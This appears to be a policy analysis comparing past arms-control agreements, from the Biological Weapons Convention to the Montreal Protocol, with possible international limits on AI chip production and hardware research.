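
Negotiators have usually found factories and test sites easier to limit than laboratories. Most arms treaties restrict testing, production, stockpiles or deployment, but not research. When Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons that would also have banned research, the United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban.

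### When arms control succeeds

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares agreements since the nineteenth century and concludes that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work.

States want to limit a weapon when it seems horrible compared with its military value, for example because it is cruel, kills civilians indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to the unique political power of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control works best for weapons that aren't especially valuable.

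Whether a limit can work depends on four conditions:

- **Clarity.** Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which was technically legal. A chip treaty with a 28-nanometre cutoff would leave a similar opening for neuromorphic chips made on older processes.
- **Ability to comply.** Germany and Britain both avoided bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by mistake. Researchers could also break a ban by accident.
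- **Verification.** Each state must be able to tell whether the others are complying.
- **Number of states.** Many Cold War agreements needed only two governments. A halt on chip research would need at least six.

Legal form matters much less. Political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

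AI hardware research does poorly on the first test, since armed forces expect AI to be very useful and a faster chip is not horrible in itself. States also find it easier to ban weapons that their forces do not yet rely on, such as blinding lasers. This pattern favours early limits on neuromorphic chips over limits on GPUs.

Lamberth and Scharre see computing hardware as a promising point of control. Controls could work even if some chips got past them, because a developer needs large numbers of chips. But they want the United States to use these controls to constrain China's chip production, rather than propose a joint halt.

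### Limits on research

#### Biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The British draft treaty that followed banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no formal verification system.

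The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug and vaccine company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the company's staff split their work about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes, so the civilian work was real, though it also served as a cover.

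In 1989, the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times, without success. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed, but talks on access to Russian military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

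The Soviet programme also broke the bans on development and production, so the lack of a research ban does not explain the convention's failure. The lack of inspections matters more. The case also supports the view that informers are the best way to find secret research, though the informer in this case came forward 14 years after the convention took effect.

Soviet scientists had their own reasons to support the biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that biologists "played the military card" to get genetic engineering established. Chip researchers who lost civilian funding under a halt could likewise argue to their armed forces that their work had military value.

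#### Nuclear tests

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also had other disagreements.

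In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them without inspectors. It left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. A complete ban followed in 1996 but has never formally taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

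When the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories turned to computer simulation, and the government paid for a series of ever faster supercomputers to run the simulations. One of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the world's fastest when it entered the rankings in November 2024. The end of testing therefore gave the laboratories a lasting need for better chips. They would have a strong reason to oppose a halt on hardware research, or to demand an exemption.

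The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 came closer to limiting research. It banned the development of certain missile defences, such as those based in space. But the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban applied only once a prototype reached field testing. Neither side could have watched the other's laboratory work by satellite. A chip agreement that took effect at the factory would likewise leave earlier research unrestricted.

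#### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could cause disease. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with voluntary guidelines. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

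The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines on recombinant DNA research a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as no evidence of danger appeared. The restrictions worked because the field was small, most researchers depended on public money and few companies yet stood to lose from them, but little of this is true of AI chips.

The restraint also did not cover secret military work. While Western biologists were debating the risks of genetic engineering, the Soviet programme was trying to use it to make pathogens better weapons.

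### Limits on production and stocks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers and required them to scrap dozens of large warships. The powers exchanged inventories and told one another when they replaced a ship. The treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could identify.

The Washington Naval Treaty lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan left. It had allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, which many Japanese officers resented. A cap on chip production that fixed China's share below America's could cause similar resentment.

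Naval research continued under the treaty, with designers now looking for lighter engines and hulls so that they could fit more guns and armour into the permitted weight. Navies also put more effort into cruisers and aircraft carriers, which the treaty restricted less severely. Japan and Italy built some cruisers heavier than they admitted, since observers could count ships more easily than weigh them. Inspectors who only counted chips would likewise miss any that were more powerful than declared.

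The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of designated former missile factories. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the factories.

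The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. In 2014, long after inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also citing China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. The treaty had banned production and flight tests but not research, so American engineers could prepare while it was in force, and they had an existing naval missile to adapt. States that withdrew from a production cap on AI chips could similarly benefit from research done while the cap was in force.

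The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans development, production and stockpiling, but it has inspectors. States have declared 97 former production facilities and destroyed most of them under supervision. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. Members may still make small amounts of banned chemicals for medical research and work on defenses against chemical weapons.

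The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every violation. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Western governments blame Russia for poisonings with Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Members may demand a challenge inspection, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has ever taken place. Such inspections might also go unused under a chip treaty, so relying on them to find hidden sites would be risky.

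Chemical companies could accept the Chemical Weapons Convention because it restricts a short list of substances and leaves most of their business unaffected, whereas a cap on AI chips would restrict Nvidia's main product.

### Denying technology to others

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use goods, including semiconductors, from communist countries. Each member licensed its own exporters, and all members had to agree to exceptions. Soviet agencies got around the controls by smuggling and spying, and Soviet engineers copied Western chips such as Intel's 8080 processor. Copying kept them behind because they could start only after the West had made the chip.

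CoCom lasted while its members feared the same enemy and broke up after the Cold War. It probably widened the Soviet lag in computing, although central planning would have slowed Soviet chipmakers anyway. The lag is weak evidence that today's controls can hold China back for as long, because China has a large commercial chip industry, which the Soviet Union lacked. CoCom also did not slow chip research in the West.

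The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member countries restrict exports of nuclear materials and equipment. The group has no inspectors of its own, so it depends on national licensing and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It has made weapons programmes slower and more expensive but has not stopped all of them.

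Uranium enrichment offers a close precedent for limiting hardware research. Early enrichment plants were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges eventually did the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity, so a secret plant could be much smaller. In 1960, West Germany and the Netherlands made their centrifuge research secret at the request of the United States. But the research continued, and in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan used the technology to build nuclear weapons, and Khan later sold it to other countries.

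Secrecy may have delayed the spread of centrifuges, but it could not undo the discovery. Chip research raises the same concern as centrifuges about smaller hidden sites. But a stolen chip design would be less useful than a stolen centrifuge design because the thief would still need an advanced factory.

### Replacing a profitable product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed to reduce production and later to end almost all of it. They report their output and trade, while scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected increase in emissions of one CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply.

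The Montreal Protocol is still in force, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Countries in the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. Manufacturers such as DuPont, the largest producer, could also sell substitutes. Research made those substitutes possible, so the agreement encouraged research instead of limiting it.

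AI chips have no comparable substitute. A processor with a built-in meter might be the nearest equivalent, since companies could profit from replacing older chips with it if a halt on hardware research exempted its development.

### How AI chips compare

The table gives rough scores for each technology at the time its limit began. "Visibility" means how easily outsiders could detect the restricted activity, including through inspections if the agreement allowed them.

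| What the limit covered | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility | Producers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Medium | High for related biology | Low | Many possible | Massive secret violation |
| Nuclear tests above ground | High | Low | High | Four countries | Signatories moved tests underground |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Unclear | Low at first | Low | Few laboratories | Short pause, then looser rules |
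| Battleships | High | Low | High | Five main powers | Lasted 14 years |
| INF missiles | High | Low | High | Two parties | Lasted 31 years |
| Chemical weapons | Medium | High for related chemicals | Medium | Many possible | Mostly held |
| Chips for communist countries | High | High | Medium | Few countries | Lasted 44 years, with leaks |
| Nuclear supplies | High | Medium | Medium | Few countries | Slowed the spread of weapons |
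| CFCs | Low | High | High | Few large companies | Almost complete phase-out |
| **AI chip production** | High | Very high | High | Very few companies | No joint limit yet |
| **AI hardware research** | High | Very high | Low, but higher in factories | Many teams | No joint limit yet |

AI chip production resembles the more successful cases in that it is visible and involves few producers. But none of the joint limits in the table covered something with both high military and high commercial value. The two closest matches, CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, let their members keep the technology and denied it to others. A cap that applied equally to the United States and China would have no close precedent.

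AI hardware research looks more like biology did in 1972, with many teams, civilian uses and low visibility. It is also more valuable to armed forces and companies than biology was then. Process development is the exception because it takes place in a few large factories.

The table cannot show how much politics mattered. Similar technologies have had different histories depending on whether their owners trusted one another. The table also cannot establish a general rule, because it covers only a few cases chosen for their relevance.

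### Are chips like uranium?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The argument for comparing chips with uranium is based on how they are produced. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that governments might regulate. Both also need expensive plants and equipment from few suppliers. Hatz also discusses a study of nuclear verification by Mauricio Baker, who argues that checks on AI could become as manageable as past nuclear ones if governments focused on hardware and prepared early.

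Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no equivalent measurement of an AI system would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Finished chips have measurable properties, such as speed and power use, so the comparison with nuclear arms control suits limits on chips better than limits on AI models. The comparison is least useful for limits on research, where there may be nothing to measure.

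The first major difference between uranium and AI chips is how much civilian and military needs overlap. Most nuclear power stations use uranium containing about 3% to 5% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, while weapons typically use about 90%. Inspectors can measure the concentration, and electricity companies lose nothing by keeping it low. With chips, a company running a chatbot and an army planning an attack could both use the same Nvidia processor. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. And because chips are not radioactive, inspectors cannot find them with radiation detectors.

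Chips and AI methods also improve much faster than nuclear materials. For decades the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb, but a comparable figure for chips would not last. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and chips delivered 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, the hardware cost of reaching a given AI capability would fall by a factor of about 1,800 in five years. Halting chip research would make such a figure last only somewhat longer, because the algorithmic gains alone would still reduce the cost by a factor of 243.

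Nuclear history also suggests when rivals might agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In a study cited by Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the rejection to Soviet fears that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

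If chips follow that pattern, China would be more willing to accept a halt after it had caught up. By then, its own chipmaking tools would also make the halt harder to verify.
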